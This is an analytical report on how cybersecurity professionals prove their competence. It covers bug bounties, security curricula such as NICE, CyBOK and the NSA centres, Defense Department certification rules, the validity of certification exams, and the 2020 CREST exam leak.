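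Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, describe bounty hunting as piecework. Companies pay for each flaw on terms that vary widely, and hunters have neither the job security of permanent security staff nor their access to the company. On this account, a bounty programme can help a company avoid hiring people as well as help people get hired. Ellis and Stevens spoke to hackers, while the managers in Plantin and Hurel's study saw bounties more favourably, but both studies report that a small number of hunters collect most of the rewards.

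Legal risk is harder to avoid. Independent researchers lack the written permission that penetration testers have, so they may be breaking a law or a product's terms of service. Outside testers of AI systems have the same problem. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom about 130 projects and incidents. Some had abandoned projects or kept flaws secret. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) quotes one as saying that nobody can have a "functional security research career without taking some level of risk". The researchers cited contract law more often than anti-hacking laws. Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk, so the study doesn't show how common these problems are.

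These risks affect hiring because researchers get no public credit for flaws that stay secret or talks that never take place. Many bounty programmes now promise not to sue hunters who follow the rules, and six of the hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues would not consider a programme without such a promise. Some programmes forbid hunters to publish what they find, which protects the company but leaves hunters with less to show employers.

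Personal contacts remained important even for people with strong records. The L0pht's members were more comfortable joining @stake because they knew people there. They and the security expert Dan Geer each decided partly based on what the other would do. Katie Moussouris, who later became prominent in bug bounties, joined after her friend Weld Pond contacted her. These friends could judge each other's work, but an equally good stranger might never have heard about the job.

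### A finding or an exam pass?

In Michael Spence's terms, a difficult public finding is a strong signal, since weak applicants would struggle to produce one. It is also a direct sample of a penetration tester's work, and a good report shows an employer how the applicant noticed the flaw, tested it and explained it. *The Black Report* (2019), a survey of hackers, found that 76% thought technical certifications were a poor indication of technical ability. People who have succeeded without certifications have some reason to play them down, although multiple-choice exams do leave practical skill untested.

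However, published findings don show how often a hacker failed. If two applicants have each published one serious flaw, their public records look the same even if one searched five systems to find it and the other searched two hundred. An exam score reflects wrong answers as well as right ones, and the exam covers subjects the candidate would rather avoid. A CISSP is at least evidence of breadth and experience, whereas a brilliant finding about Windows passwords doesn't show that the finder knows about anything else.

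Public findings are also little help in choosing a security manager. A manager who persuades a board to replace outdated software may prevent several breaches, but has no discovery to publish and usually cannot discuss the details.

The employer's expertise matters too. @stake and Microsoft employed people who could judge the quality of a technical report. A hospital with no security staff can at most check whether a vendor acknowledged the flaw or a respected conference accepted the talk. An exam result is much easier for it to use. Neither kind of evidence settles whether the applicant is trustworthy, as Cambridge Technology Partners discovered when it let the L0pht test its voicemail.

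AI is making published flaws harder to interpret as evidence of skill. According to *Above the Parapets* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. If a weak applicant can use such a model to produce a finding that once took an expert weeks, the finding no longer distinguishes the applicant from the expert. Employers would learn more by asking applicants to explain how they found the flaw, or by watching them look for another.

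## How was it decided what security students should learn?

In 1999 the US National Security Agency (NSA) named seven universities as centres of academic excellence in security education, because the intelligence agencies needed trained staff. According to NSA's *National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity Journal* (2020), there were no textbooks yet, so the seven shared their teaching materials. One of them was Idaho State University, which had hosted the meetings that led to the CISSP. By September 2020 there were 334 centres, including 116 community colleges, which mostly teach two-year degrees. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, added 28 in April 2026, bringing the total to more than 490, according to its chief information officer's news page, DoW CIO (2026).

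The NSA judges courses against its own list of what students should learn. Other organisations have written lists too, and they don't all describe the subject the same way.

### Lists of topics and lists of tasks

The NICE Framework, named after the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education, is a US government catalogue of security work. It divides the field into work roles, such as digital forensics, and lists what people in each role do and need to know. NIST first published it in August 2017, after about ten years of development, and issued the current version, 2.2.0, on 28 April 2026, according to NIST's *Change Logs*. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) lists 962 tasks, 693 statements of knowledge and 556 of skill.

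In 2017, a joint task force of computing and engineering societies, including ACM, IEEE and IFIP, published CSEC2017, a set of international guidelines for designing cybersecurity degrees. It covers eight subject areas, from data and software security to the organisational and societal sides of the field. ABET, a non-profit that accredits individual degrees in engineering and computing, expects a cybersecurity degree to cover fundamental topics from all eight. ABET accreditation is voluntary. The NSA requires a centre's university or college to have general accreditation, which assesses the whole institution rather than its security degree.

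The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK) is a British-led reference work first published in full in October 2019. Like CSEC2017, it is organised by topic, whereas NICE starts from tasks.

The difference shows in how each document covers software vulnerabilities. CyBOK covers them mainly in its chapters on software security, web and mobile security, and the secure software lifecycle, and CSEC2017 has an area for software security. The NSA's list consists of "knowledge units", each a group of related topics with a few things students should be able to do by the end. One unit in NSA's *Cyber Defense (CAE-CD) Knowledge Units (KUs)* (2024) covers vulnerability analysis. *NICE Framework v2.2.0 Protection & Defense (PD) Category* lists all 15 tasks for the NICE work role of the same name. The table matches some of the NSA's topics with the nearest NICE tasks.

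| Topic in the NSA's unit | Nearest task in the NICE role |
|---|---|
| Tools and techniques for identifying vulnerabilities | Identify vulnerabilities |
| Mitigation strategies | Recommend vulnerability remediation strategies |
| Effectiveness of proposed countermeasures | Recommend cost-effective security controls |
| Root causes of vulnerabilities | None |
| When vulnerabilities must be disclosed | None |
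| None | Prepare audit reports |

A lecturer can turn the topics into lectures fairly directly, but a student could attend them all without ever testing a network. The tasks are more useful to an employer writing a job description but less useful for planning a course, because the lecturer has to work out what someone must understand before attempting them. NICE also attaches 63 statements of knowledge and 18 of skill to the role, so it contains a topic list as well. NIST has started matching individual tasks to knowledge in some of the newer or revised roles.

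Some tasks are also too broad to teach from. NICCS's *NICE Framework Task statement ID*, a page on a government careers site, lists "Identify vulnerabilities" under seven work roles, including privacy compliance and digital forensics. A privacy officer reviewing how a hospital shares patient records would need quite different training for this task from an investigator examining a hacked laptop.

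Neither list fully describes the work of the hackers who embarrassed Microsoft. The NICE role mostly involves checking an organisation's systems against its policies and known vulnerabilities, while the hackers looked for unknown vulnerabilities in products that thousands of organisations used. The hackers also disagreed with CERT about when to publish a flaw, a question that appears in the NSA's unit but not among the 15 tasks.

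### How CyBOK was compiled

ISC2's founders had left a committee to define their common body of knowledge. *A framework for mapping organisational workforce knowledge profile in cyber security* (Nautiyal and Rashid, 2024) describes how CyBOK's organisers consulted far more people. The organisers spent nine months of 2017 deciding what the field included and settled on 19 knowledge areas. Specialists then wrote a chapter on each, and other specialists and the public reviewed the chapters. Over about four years the project involved more than 115 experts and received over 1,600 comments, and the chapters cite more than 2,200 sources.

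The organisers wanted only fundamental, broadly accepted knowledge, and they looked for it in research papers, textbooks, industry reports and standards. This helps keep out fads, but techniques that practitioners use and have not written up may never be included, and new ones have to wait for general acceptance. Version 1.1, released in July 2021, added applied cryptography and formal methods (using mathematics to prove that a system behaves as intended) and substantially revised the chapter on network security. Nautiyal and Rashid described no later version in 2024.

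Because CyBOK covers the whole field, it can serve as a common scale for comparing courses and credentials. On this scale, human, organisational and regulatory subjects make up 33% of the CISSP and 75% of the CISM, ISACA's certification for security managers. Nautiyal and Rashid also report an earlier comparison of curricula and skills frameworks, in which NICE emphasised attacks and defences and CSEC2017 covered a wider range of subjects.

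They use the same scale to profile a team. For each employee, they list the CyBOK topics covered by qualifications and certifications, other training, past security jobs, and current responsibilities. The team's profile includes every topic that at least one person has covered. If one employee has covered cryptography and network security, and another has covered network security and law, the team has three areas between them. It lacks forensics, for example, so the manager can hire for it, train someone or pay an outside firm. The method also separates knowledge that people use in their current jobs from knowledge they may have let lapse.

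Nautiyal and Rashid developed the method through case studies in three organisations and refined it in two workshops with practitioners. Rashid helped to create CyBOK, so this is not an independent test of CyBOK's usefulness. The team's profile is also based on what people have studied or been responsible for, rather than what they can do. Someone who crammed for the CISSP would add the same topics to it as someone who had mastered them. Because the profile combines everyone's topics, it also doesn't show whether ten people know a subject or only one, whose departure would leave the team without that knowledge.

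### Teaching to the list

To become a centre, a university first asks the NSA to validate a programme of study, usually a degree. The university names the three work roles from NICE or a similar military framework that best fit the programme, and maps its courses to the NSA's knowledge units. It also submits syllabuses, lab exercises and samples of students' work. Reviewers from the NSA and existing centres assess the application. Under the NSA's 2025 requirements for cyber defence centres, which take effect in 2026, a bachelor's degree must cover 22 units: three foundational, five core and 14 optional.

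The mapped courses must cover at least 75% of the topics in a unit, and one course should not normally cover more than five units. A university therefore needs at least five compulsory courses to reach 22 units. Electives do not count, since a student could graduate without taking them. At least three of the courses must include hands-on labs.

The universities still have a lot of choice. They can pick a technical core, which includes programming, networking and cryptography, or a non-technical one, which includes law, risk and management, and then choose from 60 optional units. Two designated bachelor's degrees could share as few as three of their 22 units. An employer therefore cannot assume that an applicant who studied at a centre can program, and has to check which programme they took.

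Designation makes a university eligible for grants and for a military scholarship scheme that had paid out more than $92 million by 2020, but it doesn't guarantee funding. In the early years, only about 57% of first-time applications for designation succeeded. After the NSA introduced mentoring in 2016, the rate rose to 87% within a year. Some of that rise may have come from better applications rather than better teaching, because mentors helped universities interpret and document the requirements. The mentoring scheme also steered immature programmes into developing further before they applied.

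Once a programme is validated, the university must keep the mapped courses in line with the units. Before making a change that would break the match, it must get a second programme validated, so that it always has at least one. This stops a university from winning the designation and then dropping the difficult material, but it also makes it harder to replace an old topic with a new one that the NSA has not yet listed.

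The universities have considerable influence over the list. Of the 27 contributors named in the 2024 edition, 22 came from colleges and academic centres in the programme, five worked for the NSA, and none came from a private company. Academics know what can fit in a course, but they also have a reason to prefer units their departments already teach.

Britain uses a similar process with a different list. Universities that want the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, to certify their degrees must map them to CyBOK. Each degree has to cover only the areas relevant to its focus.

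### Can the graduates do the work?

According to the NSA's programme page, *National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity*, designation assures that teaching "is producing the qualified workforce needed by the nation". The designation process mainly checks what universities teach and how they assess it. For each learning outcome, a university must report how it tested students, their average score and what it plans to improve. Reviewers see some of the students' work, but the university's own lecturers set and mark it.

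Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024), a working group in the NICE community, asked whether colleges could show that their students could perform the framework's tasks. They conceded that current practice might lack "reportable evidence on assessment efficacy", but pointed out that employers still hire graduates and keep them. They said they started from the belief that security education works. Being hired is some evidence of ability, and being kept on is better evidence, but an employer who is short of staff may hire and keep a mediocre graduate.

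Other evidence is less favourable to the universities, though also indirect. *CyberAI*, by Kaza, Taylor and colleagues, cites research that found large gaps between what security programmes teach and what employers expect, and other work linking too little hands-on practice to poorer job prospects. A small British survey by Warwick CIM found that younger practitioners matched the UK Cyber Security Council's specialisms about as well as older ones did. Warwick CIM suggests this could be because they had taken security degrees that did not exist earlier. But the respondents rated their own expertise, and the survey did not test whether degrees were the reason.

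A better test would give the same practical tasks to graduates of designated programmes, graduates of other programmes and self-taught applicants, with markers who did not know which group each person belonged to. Graduates of designated programmes might still do better because their universities admit stronger students, so the researchers would need to know how able the graduates were when they enrolled.

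### Keeping up with AI

The headings on the NSA's list change slowly, although the content under them can change. Analog telecommunications and forensic accounting were optional units in NSA/DHS's *CAE-CD Knowledge Units* (2013) and were still on the list in 2024. The 2024 list had no unit on AI and covered it only through smaller additions, such as a catalogue of attacks on AI systems in the unit on cybersecurity fundamentals.

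NIST revises NICE more often. It released three versions between March 2025 and April 2026, and the number of statements rose by about a hundred, even though NIST removed some for being too broad, such as "Skill in developing technical reports". Frequent revision makes assessments harder to evaluate. Morris and colleagues noted that nobody can study how well an assessment works unless the tasks it measures stay the same for a while.

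AI security was only a title and a short description when NIST added it to NICE in March 2024. In December 2025, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. The description also changed. The earlier version, which NICCS reproduces, included making sure that AI "is adequately contained where it is used". The new version covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, with the most benefit and the least risk, but no longer mentions containment, which is closer to the job of an AI safety engineer.

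The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act told the National Science Foundation to set up AI scholarships and to look into AI centres like the NSA's security centres, according to slides from CAE Community (2025). Twelve academics from nine institutions led the drafting of new AI knowledge units for the NSA's centres, with comments from more than 200 people and help from AI assistants. Kaza and colleagues, who include the lead authors, say the work took less than five months from first draft to release.

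The units support two programmes. AICyber teaches students to use AI in ordinary security work, and SecureAI teaches them to protect AI systems. SecureAI is more mathematical and includes deep learning and adversarial learning, the study of how attackers can mislead a model, so it is closer to an AI red-teamer's work. Sixteen institutions took part in a pilot from March to June 2025, 12 for AICyber and four for SecureAI. By July 2026, 12 institutions had validated programmes, but only three of them had one in SecureAI, according to NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a set of webinar slides. Only existing centres in cyber defence or cyber operations can apply (CAE Community), which makes the new programmes quicker to approve but excludes universities that are strong only in AI.

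Even the fast version may be too slow. The academics who wrote the units told the webinar that AI was changing faster than they could develop the curriculum, and they had already begun revising it. Employers' needs are changing too. In a 2025 ISC2 survey, AI was the skill that security teams most often said they needed, at 41%. In a 2026 ISC2 survey, 56% of respondents said that AI had reduced the need for entry-level security staff over the past year, and 12% said it had increased it. ISC2 sells AI courses, so it has an interest in the first figure. Its interest in the second is less obvious, because that figure is bad news for the newcomers it hopes to recruit. Universities only have to show every five years that their courses match the units, and a student who started a four-year degree during the 2025 pilot will not graduate until 2029.

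## How did certificates become a condition of employment?

Exam bodies and universities could set standards but could not make employers use them. The US Department of Defense (DoD) had far more power to impose standards, because it employed security staff itself and bought services from companies that employed many more. On 15 August 2004 it issued Directive 8570, on the training and certification of people who protected its systems. The detailed rules followed in a manual, *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005), which required anyone working in information assurance (the department's name for information security) to hold a certification from an approved list. Every certification on the first list came from a private organisation.

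### A list for every level

The manual split security jobs into technical and management categories, with three levels in each. Technical staff at level I looked after individual computers and their software, those at level II networks, and those at level III groups of networks under a single security policy. Each person needed one certification from the list for their level.

| Level | Technical jobs | Management jobs |
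|---|---|---|
| I | A+, Network+, SSCP | Security+, GISF, GSLC |
| II | Security+, GSEC, SCNP, SSCP | CISSP, CISM, GSLC |
| III | CISSP, CISA, SCNA, GSE | CISSP, CISM, GSLC |

CompTIA, ISC2, ISACA, SANS and SecurityCertified.Net issued these 13 certifications. The four that begin with G are SANS's GIAC exams. The SSCP is a more junior ISC2 certification than the CISSP.

A person's duties determined the level of certification they needed, whatever their job title or rank. A mechanic or an infantry soldier who spent a few hours a week looking after a computer system counted as security staff. Anyone who performed even one task from a higher level needed a certification for that level.

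New civilian staff had to agree to get certified as a "condition of employment". They had six months from the day they took on security duties, while people already in post had up to four years. The department paid for its own staff to get certified. Those who missed the deadline could no longer change system settings and user accounts, and had to work under supervision or move to other duties. Senior officials could waive the requirement for up to six months if they were badly short of people. Even the first version of the rule required technical staff to pass a practical evaluation on the job as well as exams.

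The department set this requirement as an employer and a customer, not as a licensing authority, so anyone it turned away could lawfully do the same work for a bank. Within defence, though, people now needed a credential that had once been optional.

### Contractors and the issuers' market

The rule also covered contractors, whose staff generally had to hold the right certification before they started. Under the procurement guidance in *Information assurance contractor training and certification*, officials recorded each contractor's certification status and changed existing contracts to require certification. A standard contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Information Assurance Contractor Training and Certification* (2008), made the companies responsible for their staff's compliance. The government did not pay for contractors' exams, according to what appears to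 be a copy of official guidance on the site of ONLC Training Centers, which sells courses.

A company that wanted defence work therefore had good reason to recruit people who were already certified, whether or not its managers thought the exams were any good. In an article on NIST's website, a recruiter who had worked on one such contract recalled that excellent candidates who did not yet have the certification were "immediately a hard no", even when their experience, location and salary all fitted.

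A place on the list brought issuers customers who had to hold a certification and had to renew it, because an expired one did not count. Issuers still had to compete with one another, since every level had several options and each part of the department could pick one as its own standard. The list grew from 13 certifications in 2005 to about 35 by early 2023, partly because the department added categories for specialists such as incident responders. It had reached 61 by March 2026, according to *DOD 8140 Deep Dive*, a set of briefing slides by a Pentagon official (Isnor, 2026).

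ISC2 advertised in 2024 that its certifications covered 85% of the 54 work roles then approved, "more than any other provider", and that the CISSP alone covered 24. The same page invited readers to book a meeting about complying with the rules. Demand for certificates continues because about 10,000 cyber staff leave the department each year, according to DoW CIO's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025), and their replacements have to qualify.

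The department also used its buying power to pressure the issuers. Some of the 13 original certifications lacked the ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation that the CISSP had gained in 2004, and their issuers had to obtain it within two years or lose their place on the approved list. Only government employees could sit on the council that approved certifications, so issuers could not vote on their own.

### From levels to work roles

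The six levels were a crude way to describe security work, since a level III technical job might involve designing a network or investigating an intrusion, and the same four certifications were accepted for both. In August 2015 the department replaced the 2004 directive with Directive 8140, DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Management* (2015), which organised people by work role and extended the rules to people who attack enemy systems, gather intelligence or run ordinary IT. But the 2005 manual and its list stayed in force for more than seven years after that, until the department cancelled them in February 2023 with Manual 8140.03, DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023).

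Under the new manual, managers assign each job up to three work roles from the military counterpart of the NICE Framework. They also decide whether the job needs basic, intermediate or advanced proficiency. The person in the job then qualifies in two stages.

The first stage, which the department calls foundational, is about knowledge. A person usually needs just one of an approved degree, training course or certification. To be approved for a role, a course must cover at least 70% of the role's core tasks, knowledge and skills, so two approved courses could share as little as 40% of that core. Certifications must also meet a 70% threshold, and an independent reviewer checks whether they do.

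In the second stage, which the department calls residential, the person has to show they can do the job. Normally they work for a time under the direct supervision of someone who documents how they perform. An assessment in a simulated environment can also count. This stage has to cover all the relevant tasks, so it should catch gaps that the first one leaves. The department's own staff have nine months from starting the role to finish the first stage and 12 months to finish the second. After that they need 20 hours of professional development a year.

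Experience can now count in place of a credential, as the recruiter whose candidates had been turned away hoped, but only in limited cases. These chiefly involve federal civilians who already held such jobs when the manual took effect, and even they have to complete the second stage. An experienced outsider without a recent degree or a listed credential gains little.

Contractors still face something close to the old rule. They must meet the first stage on the day they start, although a degree or course can now replace the certification. They are exempt from the second stage, the check of performance, unless the contract requires it. According to a description on NIST's website, the draft manual would move "away from a compliance-based approach", but that change depends mostly on the second stage, which many contractors will never face.

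### How far the change had got by 2026

The manual gave the department two years to qualify its cybersecurity staff and three years for most other cyber staff. DoD CIO's *DoD 8140 Implementation Timeline* (2023) then set separate deadlines for the two stages, giving people longer to complete the on-the-job part. According to Isnor's slides, staff who carry out cyber attacks and related operations now have until February 2027 to complete the first stage, a year after the manual's original deadline.

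The armed services' first progress report, in February 2025, covered about 10% of the cyber workforce, whether or not they had qualified, and the second, due in February 2026, was to cover about 90%. For the second report, the services only had to answer yes or no on whether each member of the cybersecurity staff had passed the on-the-job stage. A common guide and tool for running that stage were not due until the second quarter of 2026, so "yes" may have meant different things in different places. The Army and Air Force were still expected to compile their figures by hand.

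The reports did not yet cover contractors. In early 2026, the federal code still contained the 2008 contract clause, which cited the manual that the department had cancelled three years earlier. From 1 February 2026, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* (2026) removed the contents of the section of the procurement rules that required officials to use the clause. The 2023 manual still covers contractors and requires officials to write its standards into new contracts.

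The alternatives to commercial exams have grown faster than the exams. In September 2025 the department stopped requiring that a qualifying degree have ABET accreditation or come from one of the NSA's centres of academic excellence. Isnor puts the number of eligible institutions at more than 3,500, compared with about 490 centres. According to DoW CIO, the same update raised the number of approved certifications by 13% and approved government courses by 38%. A service can now train its own people without buying an exam, so the issuers' market is less secure than it was under the 2005 manual.

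The department is also extending the scheme to AI. It added 11 data and AI roles to its framework in September 2022, according to the DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Management*. These include one role for specialists who test and evaluate AI systems and another for specialists in AI risk and ethics. People in these roles have until February 2028 to meet the first stage.

### Private employers

Most private employers were under no such rule, but many asked for certifications anyway. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (Ullah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that 50.2% of 12,161 job advertisements collected in the summer of 2022 asked for some kind of professional certification. More than half of the advertisements came from two Australian job sites, and 30% came from Dice, an American one. The search terms included the names of eight certifications, which probably brought in more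 advertisements that mentioned one, so the figure is likely too high for the market as a whole. It also describes hiring before the release of ChatGPT, and is better treated as history than as a guide to what employers ask for now.

Personnel departments have practical reasons to filter applicants by credentials. Checking for a certification takes seconds, requires no technical knowledge, and can be done by software. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 40 of them could do it well. If 60% of those 40 are certified and 30% of the other 160 are, the filter leaves 72 people, of whom 24 are capable. The share of capable applicants rises from a fifth to a third, and the recruiter has 128 fewer applications to read.

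The filter has also rejected 16 capable people, but the employer never finds out who they were. A bad hire is much more visible, and a recruiter who shortlisted someone without the usual credential may have to explain why. Even recruiters who doubt the filter's accuracy therefore have a reason to use it.

### Entry-level jobs that require experience

Some advertisements for entry-level jobs ask for the CISSP, which requires five years of experience. A new graduate cannot meet that requirement, and someone who can is unlikely to want an entry-level salary.

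Careless copying probably explains some of these advertisements, since an employer that reuses one list of certifications for every vacancy will eventually list a senior credential for a junior job. Ullah and colleagues found that most advertisements that listed certifications did so regardless of the role, although CyberSeek, a careers site, stressed them for particular roles such as architect and consultant.

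The Defense Department's old rule could produce the same mismatch even when employers were careful. The rule set a job's level by its duties, so a junior technician with a single level III task needed the CISSP or one of three alternatives. The department later relaxed this by accepting Associates of ISC2, who have passed the CISSP exam but lack the required experience. A contractor's advertisement that asks only for a "CISSP" leaves out associate status, the only version of the credential a beginner could have.

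Employers are also under little pressure to correct such advertisements. In the survey behind SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), only 4% of respondents named entry-level jobs as the hardest to fill, while 27% named jobs for experts with at least 15 years' experience. An employer with plenty of junior applicants can ask for too much and still fill the post. Beginners may also find fewer openings. Among organisations where AI had changed security roles, 32% had cut analyst positions, where many people start.

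The Defense Department largely avoided this problem with its own recruits because it hired them first and paid for the exam afterwards. A contractor's recruits had to be certified before they started, so they or an earlier employer had usually paid. If most employers hire as the contractors did, each depends on someone else to train beginners.

### What employers said in 2026

SANS and GIAC surveyed 947 security leaders and HR staff, more than half of them in North America. Certifications were the most common way to validate skills, at 64%, ahead of skills tests during hiring, at 49%. Asked what mattered most when they hired, 55% chose technical capability, 46% work experience and 17% academic degrees. These answers are consistent if employers want capable people and treat a certification as evidence of capability. But SANS sells training and GIAC certifications, so it benefits from the finding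 that certifications matter more than degrees.

The survey also suggests that government rules influence hiring well beyond the Pentagon. Directive 8140 affected hiring at 24% of organisations, and NIS2, a European Union security law, at 30%. The share that reported an effect from any regulation rose from 40% to 95% in a year. A jump that large may partly reflect a change in the questions or in who answered them.

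Security workers were less enthusiastic. *The Cybersecurity Skills Gap Isn't What You Think* (2026) reports on a survey of 515 professionals by the research firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Nearly 80% held at least one certification, but 44% said that certifications had made little or no difference to their careers. Respondents most often named the CISSP as a certification that had made a difference (62%), followed by the CISM (19%). IANS warns that employers who filter on long lists of certifications may be screening out strong candidates. It argues that they should look for people who can work across several areas of security and explain risks to colleagues outside the field. Artico has an interest in this conclusion, since employers who distrust simple filters have more reason to pay a recruiter.

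Certifications may still help people get hired, despite the 44% figure. Applicants who get an interview because of a credential seldom learn that they would have been rejected without it, so they may report that it had no effect. This resembles the case in Michael Spence's model where nearly everyone acquires the signal. Employers then learn little from an applicant's certification, but they can still reject applicants who lack one. To choose among certified applicants, they need other evidence, such as the skills tests that about half of the organisations in the SANS survey already use.

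## Do security exams measure the ability to do the work?

Employers who filter applicants by certification assume that people who pass the exam are better at security work than people who fail it. That assumption can be wrong if the exam tests something other than the work, or if it tests the work so inconsistently that luck decides many of the results. Psychometricians call the first problem a lack of validity and the second a lack of reliability.

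### Validity and reliability

An exam is valid for hiring to the extent that its scores predict job performance. A researcher could check this by testing a group of applicants, hiring all of them regardless of score, and asking a supervisor who had not seen the scores to rate their work a year later. Few employers would agree to hire the applicants who failed, so the researcher usually couldn't learn how those applicants would have performed. The supervisor's ratings may also be inaccurate, since a careful security manager can still suffer a breach.

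Issuers usually rely on weaker evidence, which is that the exam's content matches the job. A job task analysis supports this by tying the questions to tasks that practitioners rate as important. But even a relevant question can reward knowledge that a candidate doesn't apply. A candidate may correctly answer that testers should check a scanner's results by hand, but never do it at work.

An exam is reliable if a candidate would get much the same result on another day, with different questions or a different examiner. Poor reliability limits validity. In the standard theory of test scores, reliability is the correlation between two equivalent versions of an exam, and the exam's correlation with job performance cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If scores on the two versions correlate at 0.49, neither can correlate with job performance at more than 0.7. Good reliability does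 not guarantee validity, since a typing test would rank candidates consistently but be almost useless for choosing a penetration tester.

### Picking an answer or doing the task

Most security certifications use supervised multiple-choice exams, according to a paper by Morris and colleagues for the NICE community about testing people on actual work tasks. Multiple choice lets an issuer check many candidates against a known baseline at little cost. A computer marks the answers, so no examiner's opinion affects the result. With 100 or more questions, one unlucky topic has little effect on a candidate's score.

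The validity of the multiple-choice format is more doubtful. The candidate knows from the question that there is a problem to solve and that the solution is among the options, while a penetration tester starts with a network and no hint about where its weaknesses are. Guessing also raises exam scores, so someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options each will score 62.5% on average.

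In a practical exam, candidates do the work on a test system. The best-known example in penetration testing is the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), from the training company OffSec. Candidates have 24 hours to break into the test machines and must also write a report, according to arakiii0's *Professional Certifications*, a practitioner's personal page. Both tasks resemble the work clients pay for. CREST, a British non-profit that accredits security testing firms and examines testers, uses practical exams as well as multiple choice. Its CRT exam tests whether candidates can carry out a basic vulnerability assessment and find known bugs in common applications, networks and databases, according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*.

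Practical exams are harder to mark. Morris and colleagues work out how an examiner might test a single task from the NICE Framework, "Identify threat tactics and methodologies". Candidates could give examples in writing, or search a simulated database, run tools on a virtual network and report what they found. The examiner has to decide how much credit to give for spotting the tactics, judging the risk, following a set procedure and using the tools well. Two experts might score the same report differently. Someone also has to confirm that the candidate did the work. This task was one of nearly 30 in its work role, and each would need its own assessment.

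Each task in a practical exam takes so long that the exam can include only a few, so luck affects the result more. Suppose candidates have to break into at least two of three machines. An able tester has an 80% chance with each machine and a weak one has a 40% chance. The able tester will pass 90% of the time and the weak one 35%. If the exam has six machines and requires four, the able tester will still pass 90% of the time, but the weak tester's chance falls to 18%. The longer exam distinguishes able candidates from weak ones much better, but it takes twice as long and needs twice as many machines.

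Practical exams can also be harder to get to. In mid-2021 CREST was holding its practical exams in three places, Heathrow, Cheltenham and Milton Keynes, according to its *Script Bulletin 1* (2021). Those centres reopened on 15 June after the pandemic closures, two months after Pearson VUE, a commercial chain of test centres, reopened its British sites.

Practical exams were still rare in 2023, as these costs would suggest. Morris and colleagues took 339 certifications from a public list that year and found that fewer than 10% used performance assessments. Performance-based questions appeared in 13% of beginners' exams and 31% of experts' exams. These figures are higher apparently because they include exams that also had multiple-choice questions. The list also included 25 certifications that the Defense Department had approved under its old rule, which made certification a condition of employment.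 Only four of those used performance-based questions.

Employers can set their own practical tests. Morris and colleagues asked 60 graduates of one college, who worked in 22 industries, whether their organisations did this when interviewing candidates. Only 23% said yes, and all of them said it had helped them find qualified people. Their agreement is weak evidence that the tests help, because an employer who found the test useless would probably have dropped it. The 23% is well below the 49% in the 2026 SANS survey. The practice may have spread between the two surveys, but they also reached very different groups of people.

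### What a pass is worth

An employer needs to know how many of the people who pass can do the job. Suppose that 100 people apply and 30 of them can do it. The exam passes 80% of those 30, which is 24 people, and 30% of the other 70, which is 21. An employer who picks at random from the 45 who pass has a 53% chance of getting someone who can do the job, up from 30% without the exam.

Now suppose that the questions leak and the pass rate among the less able applicants rises to 60%. Forty-two of them pass, along with the same 24 able ones, so the able share of those who pass falls to 24 of 66, or 36%. That is only six points higher than if the employer ignored the certification. The credential has lost most of its value, both to the employer and to the 24 able people, who did nothing wrong.

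If a more valid exam passed only 10% of the less able applicants, 24 of the 31 people who passed would be able, or 77%. The result also depends on who applies. If 50 of the 100 applicants were able, 40 of the 55 people who passed the original exam would be able, or 73%. An issuer can therefore make its credential more informative without changing the exam if it attracts stronger candidates, for instance by requiring experience.

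### The CREST leak

In August 2020 someone posted hundreds of files on GitHub and Dropbox, some with the branding of NCC Group, a security consultancy in Manchester. The files included material about CREST's exams for certified infrastructure and web application testers. One file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing, and others contained multiple-choice questions with the answers.

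The Register's *CREST* (2020) reported that the leaked files also contained walkthroughs of practical exercises. A practical exam has few exercises and new ones are expensive to build, so examiners have good reason to reuse them. A candidate with a walkthrough only needs to remember the steps, so the exam measures memory, as a leaked multiple-choice paper would.

On 12 August CREST told its members that it had already retired the leaked elements between June 2018 and July 2020. More files appeared within days, and The Register's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020) reports that CREST suspended both exams for up to a month while it reviewed them. CREST also appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, and the National Cyber Security Centre assisted.

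*CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that during the year-long inquiry, the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and reviewed about 400 files, 25 of them of concern. CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. An employee had improperly discussed the exams, and another person had made notes based on them. CREST held the company "vicariously responsible" as their employer and made it accept new security and process requirements, but did not expel it. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021).

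CREST found no anomalies suggesting that NCC Group's candidates had benefited, a point NCC Group (2021) stressed in its reply. The company accepted CREST's requirements, and added that the activities had not continued after 2014 and that there was no evidence it had known about or condoned them.

The lack of evidence of an unfair advantage is only mildly reassuring. If CREST retired the leaked elements in 2018 or later, notes from 2014 may have matched a live exam for more than three years. A small amount of cheating would also be hard to detect in the results. In the example above, if only seven of the 70 less able applicants had seen the leaked questions, the expected number of passes would have risen from 45 to about 47.

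Outsiders cannot check how the investigator assessed whether candidates had gained an advantage. In May 2021 CREST announced that it would not publish the investigator's full report because it contained information given in confidence. The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) reports that practitioners were angry and that some thought CREST was burying the scandal. In August CREST published a final statement with a report of its own. Confidentiality may have been necessary to get witnesses to talk, but employers still had to take the conclusion on trust.

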